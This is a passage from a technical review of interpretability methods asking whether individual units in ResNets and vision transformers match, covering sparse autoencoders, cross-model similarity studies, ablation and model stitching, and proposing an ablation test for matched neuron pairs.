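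Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, extended the approach to brain recordings. They reported that axes were consistent between individuals, between artificial networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks. The artificial networks were again convolutional. They also found that the shared axes have practical advantages, such as fewer active neurons and less wiring to later stages, which would explain why separate networks arrive at similar axes.

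Khosla and Williams included vision transformers in one experiment, which used brain scans of people looking at 1,000 photographs. They compared ResNet50, AlexNet, ViT-B/16 and a hybrid of a ResNet and a transformer with three visual pathways in the brain. With regression, all four networks predicted the scans about equally well. With soft matching, the convolutional networks scored higher than the transformers as models of the ventral stream, the pathway most closely tied to recognising objects.

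This shows how much the choice between combinations and single units can change a conclusion about architecture. But the experiment used each network's penultimate representation, which consists of averaged channels in a ResNet and residual stream coordinates in a standard vision transformer. The transformers may have scored lower because of this difference in units. Brain scans also measure small volumes of tissue that each contain many neurons, so the brain measurements did not represent single neurons either.

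### Best matches among VGG, ResNet-50 and vision transformers

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, come closer to a comparison of single units across the two architectures. They start from a theory of when training should produce matching neurons. Suppose a list of hidden variables z, such as the amounts of fur and wheels, determines an image and the probabilities of its labels. If a network has at least as many neurons as there are independent variables that affect the labels, the best classifier has activations of the form

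h(z) = Az + ν(z)

where A is a fixed table of weights and ν(z) is a part that the final classification step ignores. This result does not settle what A is. Two networks could both classify as well as possible and mix the same variables in different ways, like the ResNet and the transformer in the example above.

Zhou and Klindt then prove that stricter conditions remove the mixing. Each neuron represents one variable if the network has exactly as many neurons as variables, its activations cannot be negative, and it keeps its total activity as low as possible. The proof also requires assumptions about how the variables are distributed. Two networks that meet these conditions would have matching neurons, apart from their order and scale.

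Training does not always reach this solution, even in a simulation with five variables. Without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, three of ten runs reached an average correlation of 0.9 between neurons and their variables within a million training steps, compared with all ten runs at a weight decay of 0.03. Networks that differ only in a routine training setting could therefore have different numbers of matching neurons. Real networks probably also violate the condition on size. Dravid and colleagues, for instance, assume that features outnumber neurons.

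To test the idea on real networks, Zhou and Klindt ran the 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set through four of them and recorded one response per image for each unit:

| Network | Units compared | Number |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | A fully connected layer | 4,096 |
| ResNet-50 | Final channels, averaged over positions | 2,048 |
| ViT-B/16 | Coordinates of the class token | 768 |
| DINOv2, Small | Coordinates of the class token | 384 |

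One study measured how well each unit matched another network by taking its highest absolute correlation with any unit in that network. It also gave each unit the automatic interpretability score that Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel introduced in 2024. In all twelve directed pairs of networks, including those between a convolutional network and a transformer, units with higher interpretability scores tended to have better matches.

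This fits the theory and agrees with Dravid and colleagues' finding that matched neurons in transformers more often have one meaning. It does not establish how many ResNet neurons have counterparts in a transformer. The transformer units are class token coordinates, not feed-forward neurons. The comparison also uses absolute correlations, so a unit that becomes less active for dogs can match one that becomes more active.

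Chance correlations are a minor problem. With 50,000 images, the best match among 4,096 unrelated units would typically have a correlation below 0.02. A more serious problem is that all four networks distinguish broad groups such as animals and vehicles, so many of the matches might survive a random rotation of one network's units. The link with interpretability also has a simpler possible explanation, which is that a unit that barely responds to image content would be hard to interpret and to match, whether or not it mixes several features.

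### Sparse autoencoders in place of neurons

When single neurons mix features, researchers can try to recover the features first and compare those. A sparse autoencoder does this by rewriting a vector of activations x as a few active codes:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

W_enc and W_dec are learned tables of weights, and b is a learned list of constants. TopK keeps the K largest codes and sets the rest to zero. Training makes the reconstruction x̂ as close to x as possible. The codes, which researchers call features, usually far outnumber the coordinates in x, and each has its own direction, a column of W_dec.

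An autoencoder can undo the rotation in the example if the features are sparse. If most images contain fur or wheels but rarely both, the points (b₁, b₂) lie mainly along two lines. An autoencoder limited to one code per image fits these points best when its directions lie along those lines. Its fur code then correlates almost perfectly with the ResNet's fur neuron. If the amounts of fur and wheels both followed bell curves, the points would form a round cloud, and no pair of axes would fit better than any other.

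Zhou and Klindt tested how much sparsity helps in a simulation that compressed 16 variables into eight dimensions. Dictionary learning, a method related to autoencoders, recovered the variables with an average correlation of about 0.86 when one was active at a time, but the correlation dropped notably when two or three were active. An autoencoder's features are therefore estimates of what a network represents, and a poor estimate for either network can hide a feature that the two share.

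#### Features in three vision transformers

In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders throughout three vision transformers: CLIP, DINOv2 and one trained on labels. They chose autoencoders that explained more than 85% of the variance. They then annotated 200 features per layer by hand, 6,600 in total.

The researchers sampled 640 visualisations per layer from both features and neurons and rated them without knowing which was which. A unit scored 1 if it was interpretable, 0.5 if it might be, and 0 if it was not. Sixteen people from outside the field also took part, and both groups judged the features significantly more interpretable than the neurons in every layer. The scores were higher in early and late layers than in the middle, where some features represented things like vanishing points or the gap between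 two objects.

The autoencoders worked on the residual stream, and the neurons in the comparison were apparently its coordinates, so the ratings do not show that autoencoder features are clearer than feed-forward neurons. Running the same blind test on feed-forward neurons would provide that comparison.

Kim and colleagues also measured how well a small set of units accounts for a network's answer. They selected the units with the largest estimated effects on the correct category's score and calculated how much of the score those units preserved without the rest. The percentages below average over sets of different sizes, using 1,500 images:

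| Units kept | ViT trained on labels | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 24.9% | 24.7% | 25.0% |
| Selected neurons | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Selected features | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

A few features thus carry information that is spread over many coordinates. The difference is largest in CLIP, so a search for single coordinates would do especially badly there.

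Some of the features resemble well-known neurons in convolutional networks. In the second layer of the transformer trained on labels, Kim and colleagues found curve detectors and measured how their activation changed as a curve turned. Each detector responded most strongly to one angle, and together the detectors covered the full circle, as earlier work had found for curve neurons in convolutional networks. This comparison is more precise than giving both the same label, because it tests a whole range of responses. But they did not run a convolutional network on the same curves, so they compared types of feature rather than matching individual features to individual channels.

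Another early transformer feature responded to L-shaped corners only when they lined up with the patch grid, not when they were split between patches. A convolutional filter moves across the image in much smaller steps, so it can detect the same shape in more positions. Suppose a ResNet channel responds to all L-shaped corners and the transformer feature responds to a quarter of them. If corners are rare and both units are either on or off, their correlation is only about 0.5. An autoencoder would not improve the match in this case, because the transformer feature already has one meaning.

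The researchers also found position detectors. In early layers, these were active at particular rows, columns or patches and together covered the whole image. In deeper layers, their activity was more diffuse. Comparing autoencoder features therefore needs the same position-preserving shuffle as comparing neurons.

### One set of features for several networks

Separate autoencoders give each network its own list of features, which researchers then have to match. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, train a single list for several networks at once. Each network i has its own encoder, which turns its activations A⁽ⁱ⁾ into codes Z, and its own decoder D⁽ⁱ⁾. The codes themselves are common to all the networks. For each batch of images, training picks one network at random, encodes its activations, and uses those codes to reconstruct the activations of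 every network:

loss = Σ_j ‖A⁽ʲ⁾ − Z D⁽ʲ⁾‖

The sum runs over all the networks, including the one that supplied the codes. If code 12 stands for curves in one network, this loss pushes the other encoders to use code 12 for curves too. The networks can have vectors of different lengths because only the codes need to match.

In principle, this could align a ResNet with a vision transformer by arranging the transformer's patch tokens on the same grid as the ResNet's positions and treating all the channels at one position as a vector. Thasarathan and colleagues instead used DINOv2, SigLIP (which learns from images with captions) and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels. They describe these as different architectures, but all three are vision transformers, so their results are evidence more about differences in training than about differences between transformers and convolutional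 networks.

The researchers trained 6,144 codes on the networks' final layers. Codes from one network could partly reconstruct the activations of the others, so the networks share some information. To see which codes they share, the researchers counted how often each code was active in each network and computed

entropy = −(1 / log 3) Σ p_i log p_i

where p_i is network i's share of all the times the code was active. The entropy is 1 if the code is equally common in all three networks and 0 if only one uses it. More than 1,000 codes were at or near 1, and a second group was clustered around 0.6. A code that two networks use equally and the third never uses would have an entropy of log 2 / log 3, or 0.63.

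A code could be active equally often in all three networks, and so have an entropy of 1, even if it responded to dogs in one network and cars in the others. The researchers therefore also measured how often a code was active in all three networks at the same patch. In DINOv2, 27% of activations were shared in this way, compared with 34% in SigLIP and 33% in the label-trained transformer. For roughly the 100 most important codes, more than half of activations were shared. DINOv2 also had codes that the other networks hardly used, many of them for perspective and depth.

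Thasarathan and colleagues found that codes that were more often active in all three networks at once were also more important for reconstructing activations, with a correlation of 0.63. Part of this correlation comes from the measures themselves, because they defined importance using a code's average activation. A code that is active more often tends to have both a higher average and more chances to be active in all three networks together.

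#### How joint training can create apparent sharing

The loss rewards an encoder for predicting other networks' activations, even when its own network doesn't represent the relevant feature. Suppose DINOv2 distinguishes cows from horses, while another network represents only large brown animals. The second network's encoder can lower the loss by activating the cow code for large brown animals, because some of them are cows. The code will then be active in both networks at many of the same patches.

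To test how much the shared codes depend on joint training, the researchers also trained a separate autoencoder on each network. For each network, they paired the directions from the joint and separate autoencoders one to one and counted a pair as a match if the cosine of the angle between them was above 0.5. Of the shared codes, 38% had a match in the label-trained transformer's own autoencoder, 26% in DINOv2's and 23% in SigLIP's. Random directions produced no matches. The codes most often active in all three networks were more likely to have a match.

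Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that joint training finds some concepts that separate training may miss, but they acknowledge that it favours concepts well represented in all the networks. The 62% to 77% of codes without a match could be real features that a separate autoencoder overlooked, or products of the joint loss. Autoencoders can also differ between training runs, so the natural baseline is the overlap between two separate autoencoders trained on the same network. If that overlap were also around 30%, we could infer little about joint training from the low overlap.

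An untrained network would be another useful control. It has learned no features, so any code it appeared to share would show only that an encoder can extract the information from its activations. For a ResNet and a transformer, the most convincing result would come from separately trained autoencoders whose features matched afterwards, since neither would have been trained to match the other.

### Shared dimensions in 162 vision models

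The broadest comparison of the two architectures avoids activation axes altogether. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* covers 162 models, of which 99 are convolutional and 51 are transformers. The researchers ran 22,248 photographs through each model, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and took one vector z_i per photograph from the penultimate layer. They then computed how similar the model's vectors were for every pair of photographs:

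S_ij = exp(−‖z_i − z_j‖² / 2σ²)

Here σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Rotating a model's axes doesn't change these distances, so the ResNet and the transformer in the fur and wheels example would have the same table S.

The researchers then approximated each table S as WWᵀ, where W is a matrix of non-negative numbers with one row per photograph and 50 columns. Each column is a dimension, and its values show how strongly each photograph belongs to that dimension. One dimension might have high values for photographs of animals. Because every model's dimensions refer to the same photographs, the researchers could compare them directly, whatever the architecture.

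Each of these dimensions may correspond to one neuron, to a combination of hundreds, or to a group of similar photographs that no single direction in the model's activations picks out. The researchers described the models using dimensions rather than individual neurons because there is no standard way to match neurons across models.

To measure how widely a dimension recurs, they matched the 50 dimensions of each pair of models one to one and computed the squared cosine between matched columns. A dimension's universality score is the average of these values over the other 161 models, corrected for the agreement that remains when the photographs are shuffled. Scores ranged from 0.0003 to 0.54. Separate runs of the factorisation on a single model typically agreed at 0.84, so the most universal dimensions reached about 64% of the agreement the method could be expected to find.

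People then looked at the 64 photographs with the highest values on each of 1,059 representative dimensions. They found no interpretable pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions and 4% of the most universal. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% grouped photographs by the kind of object or concept, sometimes together with visual appearance. When the researchers repeated the analysis at three earlier depths, the more universal dimensions were again more interpretable, though fewer of them concerned kinds of objects.

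The study reports that none of architecture, training objective, training data, model size or performance explained which dimensions were universal. It is the strongest evidence so far that convolutional networks and transformers share features at the level of whole representations, because it includes many models of both kinds.

The universality score alone would not support this conclusion. Suppose a dimension recurred at 0.84 in every convolutional network and never in any other model. For a convolutional network, 98 of the other 161 models are convolutional, so the average would be 0.84 × 98/161, or about 0.51, which is close to the highest score in the study. The separate analysis of architecture makes such cases unlikely to be typical, but averaging only over pairs of one convolutional network and one transformer would directly measure how much the two architectures share.

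Dimensions with low universality can still be important. The researchers measured how much worse the approximation of S became without each dimension and found almost no relation with universality (a correlation of 0.01). Thasarathan and colleagues found a strong relation between sharing and importance, but their joint loss favours shared codes. In the present study, the researchers analysed each model separately before comparing them. A ResNet and a transformer could therefore share many recognisable dimensions but still organise much of their information differently.

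Researchers could connect the 162-model method to single neurons by correlating each shared dimension's values with the pooled responses of neurons in both networks. If one ResNet channel and one transformer neuron both correlated strongly with the dimension, they would be good candidates for a direct comparison of activation maps. If only a weighted sum of transformer neurons did, the lack of a single-neuron match would reflect how the transformer distributes the feature across several neurons.

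## Whether matched neurons do the same work

When a ResNet channel and a transformer neuron have closely matching activation maps, a researcher could make three claims. The weakest is that they respond similarly to a set of images, which the correlation itself establishes. A stronger claim is that they detect the same feature. Establishing this also requires images that separate the feature from whatever usually appears with it. The strongest claim is that the two networks use the neurons in the same way, which recordings of activations cannot establish.

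A neuron's activation depends on its incoming weights, but its effect on the network also depends on its outgoing weights. If a researcher set all of a neuron's outgoing weights to zero, its activation map and correlations would stay the same, but it would no longer affect the output. Two neurons that respond identically to dogs could also have opposite effects, one raising the score for "wolf" and the other lowering it. To find out what a neuron does, a researcher has to change its activation and measure how the output changes. The most common intervention is ablation, which replaces the activation with zero or with its average.

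### How a neuron affects later layers

A transformer neuron with the value m_i at token i adds the vector m_i w to that token's residual stream, where w is the neuron's column of W_out. The vector w is the same for every token and every image. Later attention steps can carry the neuron's contribution to other tokens, including the class token.

In a standard vision transformer, the last feed-forward layer comes after the last attention step, so what it adds to the patch tokens cannot reach the class token. Even if the patch map of a neuron in the last block perfectly matched a ResNet channel, its patch values would have no effect on the classification. Only its value at the class token, which the map leaves out, could affect the classification.

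A ResNet channel feeds the filters of the next layer. In ResNet-50, each block begins with 1 × 1 filters, so a channel from the previous block first adds a fixed vector at its own position, much as a transformer neuron does. The block's 3 × 3 filters then spread the result to neighbouring positions, using the same weights for every image. A transformer's attention weights change from image to image, so even two neurons with the same role would affect their networks in different ways. Comparing their effects on the final class scores is therefore fairer.

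Researchers can calculate how removing one of the channels that feed a ResNet's classifier would change the category scores. The classifier multiplies the channel's average activation by one weight per category and adds each result to that category's score, so setting the channel to zero removes exactly those amounts. Channels in earlier layers act through further nonlinearities, so researchers have to measure their effects by experiment.

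### Feed-forward neurons as key–value memories

*Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2023) treats each feed-forward neuron as a pair of vectors, a key and a value. The key, the neuron's row of W_in, measures how strongly a pattern is present in a token. The value, its column of W_out, determines how the token changes in response. Correlating activation maps compares what the keys detect and ignores the values.

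The researchers interpreted each value vector by comparing it with the classifier's weight vectors, one for each category. A value vector that points in nearly the same direction as the vector for "zebra" pushes a token towards that answer. In the deeper blocks, the categories had much closer matches among the value vectors than in an untrained network.

They also checked whether the network used these pairs on actual images. At each token, they took the five most active neurons and checked whether the correct category was among the top five for each neuron's value vector. For the feed-forward layers, this match rate peaked in the next-to-last blocks, where it was significantly higher for images that the network classified correctly.

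This evidence about use is suggestive, but it doesn't come from an ablation. Comparing a value vector directly with the classifier skips the layers in between, which may change the vector's effect. When Vilas and colleagues blocked attention between different patches in ViT-B/32, the share of final patch tokens that ranked the correct category first fell from 60.73% to 0.12%. This shows how much patches depend on one another, but it doesn't measure what any single neuron contributes.

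The pattern was also much weaker in a transformer that averages its patch tokens instead of using a class token. The researchers suggested that such a model may spread each category over several value vectors. ResNets also average their final positions, so differences in how neurons affect the output could come from the pooling method rather than from attention or convolution.

### What ablation shows and what it misses

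In a convolutional network, switching off the few channels most important for one type of scene can sharply reduce accuracy on that type while hardly changing overall accuracy, as Bau and colleagues found in 2020.

Ablation is harder to interpret when other neurons can compensate. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) argues that removing one neuron from CLIP's vision transformer reveals little because many neurons represent the same concept. Later layers may also make up for the loss by changing their behaviour, which researchers call self-repair. The neuron's direct contribution to the output also reveals little, because the feed-forward layers' direct contributions hardly vary between images.

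They therefore calculated what each neuron contributes through later attention heads, which they call its second-order effect:

Σ_h Σ_i (a_i^h m_i) × (P W_h w)

The sums run over all later heads h and all tokens i. Here a_i^h is the attention weight from the class token to token i, W_h is the head's weight matrix, and P maps the result into CLIP's output space. The first bracket is large when the neuron is active on tokens the head attends to, and the second bracket doesn't depend on the image.

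The researchers compared this calculation with ordinary ablation on all the neurons in layer 9 of CLIP's ViT-B/32 at once. Replacing the neurons' activations with averages and letting later layers respond left the network with 52.3% accuracy on ImageNet. Replacing only the second-order effects, which prevents later layers from responding, left it with 29.6%. The narrower intervention did more damage, which is good evidence of self-repair. But the test covered a whole layer, and later layers could compensate more or less for a single neuron. The calculation also leaves out a neuron's influence on attention weights and on later feed-forward neurons.

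Each neuron's second-order effect was significant for fewer than 2% of images and pointed in roughly one direction. That direction often combined unrelated concepts. One neuron, for instance, pushed the output towards both "yacht" and "cabriolet". A ResNet channel that detects only yachts could match this neuron on harbour photographs but affect car classification differently.

Gandelsman and colleagues also provide some evidence that what neurons detect is related to how CLIP uses them. For each category, they chose the 200 neurons whose output directions were most closely aligned with the category's name, then averaged those neurons' activation maps. The averaged map labelled 78.1% of pixels correctly as object or background, compared with 69.6% for a map based on raw attention. The neurons' activations therefore located the object even though the neurons were selected only by their effects.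 However, the selection included neurons that count against the category as well as neurons that support it, and an average over 200 maps could hide many neurons that detect one thing but are used for another.

Other experiments have changed small groups of transformer neurons directly. For example, Jiang and colleagues moved outlier tokens by editing register neurons. None of these results shows that a matched neuron in a ResNet has the same effect.

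The replacement value can also affect the result. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) tested this by removing random halves of the attention units in ViT-B/16. Accuracy fell from 80.32% to about 48% when the units' activations were replaced with zero, their mean or their most common value. It fell to 39.29% when the replacements were activations from an image of random pixels. Most attention units have values centred on zero, which would explain why the first three replacements gave similar results. After GELU, feed-forward neurons can be strongly positive but only slightly negative, so their means may lie further from zero. The choice between zero and the mean could therefore matter more for them.

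### Joining two networks

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representations. A researcher takes the early layers of network B and the late layers of network A, freezes both, and trains a simple layer between them. If r is the output of B's early layers, s is the stitching layer, and A_late is the rest of A, the new network computes

A_late(s(r(x)))

In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) define the stitching penalty as the loss of the stitched network minus the loss of A. They joined convolutional networks with a 1 × 1 convolution and transformers with a linear map applied to each token. Networks of the same design, trained from different starting weights, had penalties of at most about three percentage points. As a control, they stitched in an untrained front, which gave a high penalty, especially at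 later layers. Without freezing, the method can fail to distinguish trained fronts from untrained ones, because they found that a fully fine-tuned network could perform well even with an untrained front.

This matters for the results that join ResNets to transformers:

| Study | Networks joined | What training changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Stitchable Neural Networks* | ResNet-18 front, Swin back | All weights | Good accuracy on ImageNet |
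| *Deep Model Reassembly* | Convolutional and Swin blocks | Stitching layers and final classifier | 78.6% on ImageNet |

*Stitchable Neural Networks* (Pan, Cai and Zhuang, 2023) joined a ResNet to a Swin transformer to build efficient networks, rather than to compare representations. All the weights were trained, so the Swin layers could adapt to the ResNet's output, and the result is weak evidence that the original layers were compatible. *ReStNet* (2025) also joined ResNet-18 to a Swin transformer, using CKA to choose the join, but tested the combined network on ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet with ten categories that are easy to tell apart.

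Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Model Reassembly*, provide stronger evidence because they kept the original blocks frozen. They trained only 1.27 million of the 80.66 million weights in their best network, and its accuracy was within five percentage points of Swin-B's 83.1%. Smaller frozen combinations, which did not necessarily mix the two architectures, scored between 41.2% and 72.0%. Swin's grid shrinks from stage to stage like a ResNet's, so a plain vision transformer might be harder to join to a convolutional network.

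#### Why stitching doesn't match neurons

Even a perfect stitch would show only that one layer's output can serve as another's input. The stitching layer can mix all the neurons it receives, so it could undo a rotation like the one in the fur and wheels example and bring the penalty to zero even if no neurons matched.

The layers may not represent the same features. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) stitched a network trained on plain coloured images into one trained on greyscale digits. They gave each colour the label of a digit and trained the stitch on the coloured images. The stitched network was 100% accurate, although the images contained no digits. Clusters of random noise, one for each digit, worked too. The stitch only had to map each cluster to a region that the second network already associated with the right label.

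These experiments joined networks of identical design and, in the most extreme cases, trained the stitch on a different task from the receiving network's. They show that accuracy alone doesn't prove that two networks share features, though a successful stitch may still reflect shared features. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) attributes the problem to standard stitching ignoring invariances (changes to an image that leave a network's representation the same) and proposes a version that accounts for them.

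A failed stitch is also ambiguous. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026), which studied only transformers, found that a simple approach failed to join large models such as CLIP and DINOv2. Training the stitch to reproduce the second model's final features worked much better, so the initial failure didn't mean the models were incompatible.

A much stricter form of stitching could test individual neurons. A researcher could replace one ResNet channel's map with the map of its transformer partner, adjusting only the scale and average. If this preserved the ResNet's class scores better than using an unmatched neuron's map, the partner's map would contain information that the ResNet uses at that point. The test wouldn't show how the transformer uses its own neuron.

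### Similar outputs from differently organised neurons

Bertram and colleagues make a related criticism of CKA and other measures that compare whole layers. They distinguish decoding (what one can read out from all the neurons together) from encoding (how the individual neurons divide up their responses), and two networks can be similar in decoding but differ in encoding.

To demonstrate this, they trained small convolutional networks to recognise handwritten digits. In some, an extra training penalty pushed neurons to specialise in particular digits. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%, and CKA with the ordinary networks was 0.976, the same as among the ordinary networks. But a measure of how similarly the neurons were organised fell from 0.958 to 0.502. The specialised networks were also less accurate on heavily blurred digits (28.2% compared with 31.8%).

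Because the researchers changed the organisation deliberately, the result is causal evidence that CKA can miss a difference in organisation. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such differences. It also casts more doubt on layer-wide comparisons than on neuron matching, since a search for individual counterparts could detect that only one network has digit specialists.

In their vision transformer experiment, each unit was one coordinate of one token. The researchers selected groups of units that were either spread across the range of response patterns or concentrated in a few parts of it. Whole-population measures gave both kinds of group similarly high scores, which extends the criticism of these measures to transformers. But the units aren't feed-forward neurons, and the researchers explicitly made no claim about how neurons are organised in vision transformers, so the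 experiment doesn't show that transformers and ResNets are organised differently.

### Ablating both members of a pair

A direct test would remove each member of a matched pair from its own network and compare the changes in class scores. ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 are convenient because versions of both classify images into the same thousand categories. For neuron u, image x and category c, let

Δ_u(x, c) = s(x, c) − s_u(x, c)

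where s is the normal score and s_u is the score after ablation. The researcher would then subtract the average of Δ_u over all categories, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the network's probabilities.

For example, suppose a ResNet channel and three transformer neurons are all active on the same photograph of a dog. Removing each of them lowers the scores as follows:

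| Neuron removed | Dog | Wolf | Cat | Correlation with the ResNet channel's effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet channel | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Transformer neuron A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Transformer neuron B | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −1 |
| Transformer neuron C | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

Neuron A and the ResNet channel affect their networks in the same way, though by different amounts. Neuron B has the opposite effect, even if its activation map is identical to A's. Measuring only accuracy could miss these effects, because they may not change the network's answer.

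The test could proceed in four steps:

1. Find matched pairs on one set of images, using the controls for chance and position.
2. Ablate each neuron on a second set of images, replacing its value at every position with its average there.
3. Correlate the two neurons' effects across categories within each image, then average over images, giving more weight to those where the effects are large.
4. Repeat the comparison with unmatched transformer neurons from the same block.

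Using a separate average for each position preserves how the neuron's average activation varies across positions and removes only what varies with the image. The unmatched neurons should have about the same average activation and variance as the matched one, since strongly active neurons tend to have larger effects. Some should also be active on the same images but at different positions, because removing almost any neuron that responds to dogs might lower the score for "dog". Without these controls, that effect could be mistaken for a shared role.

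If removing either neuron changes almost nothing, the networks may not use the neurons, or other neurons may compensate for their loss (self-repair). To distinguish these cases, a researcher could ablate groups of neurons with nearly identical maps, or block later layers from responding, as in the second-order calculation. Matches from the transformer's last block need separate treatment because the neurons' values at patch tokens there cannot affect the class token.

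The amount of computation would be manageable. Testing 500 pairs, with ten control neurons per pair, would require 6,000 ablations. Running each ablation on 2,000 images would take 12 million runs, about as many as nine passes through ImageNet's training set.

None of the ablation and stitching studies described here tested matched pairs from a ResNet and a vision transformer in this way. The image edits in *Rosetta Neurons* don't test this either, because they changed only the generator.
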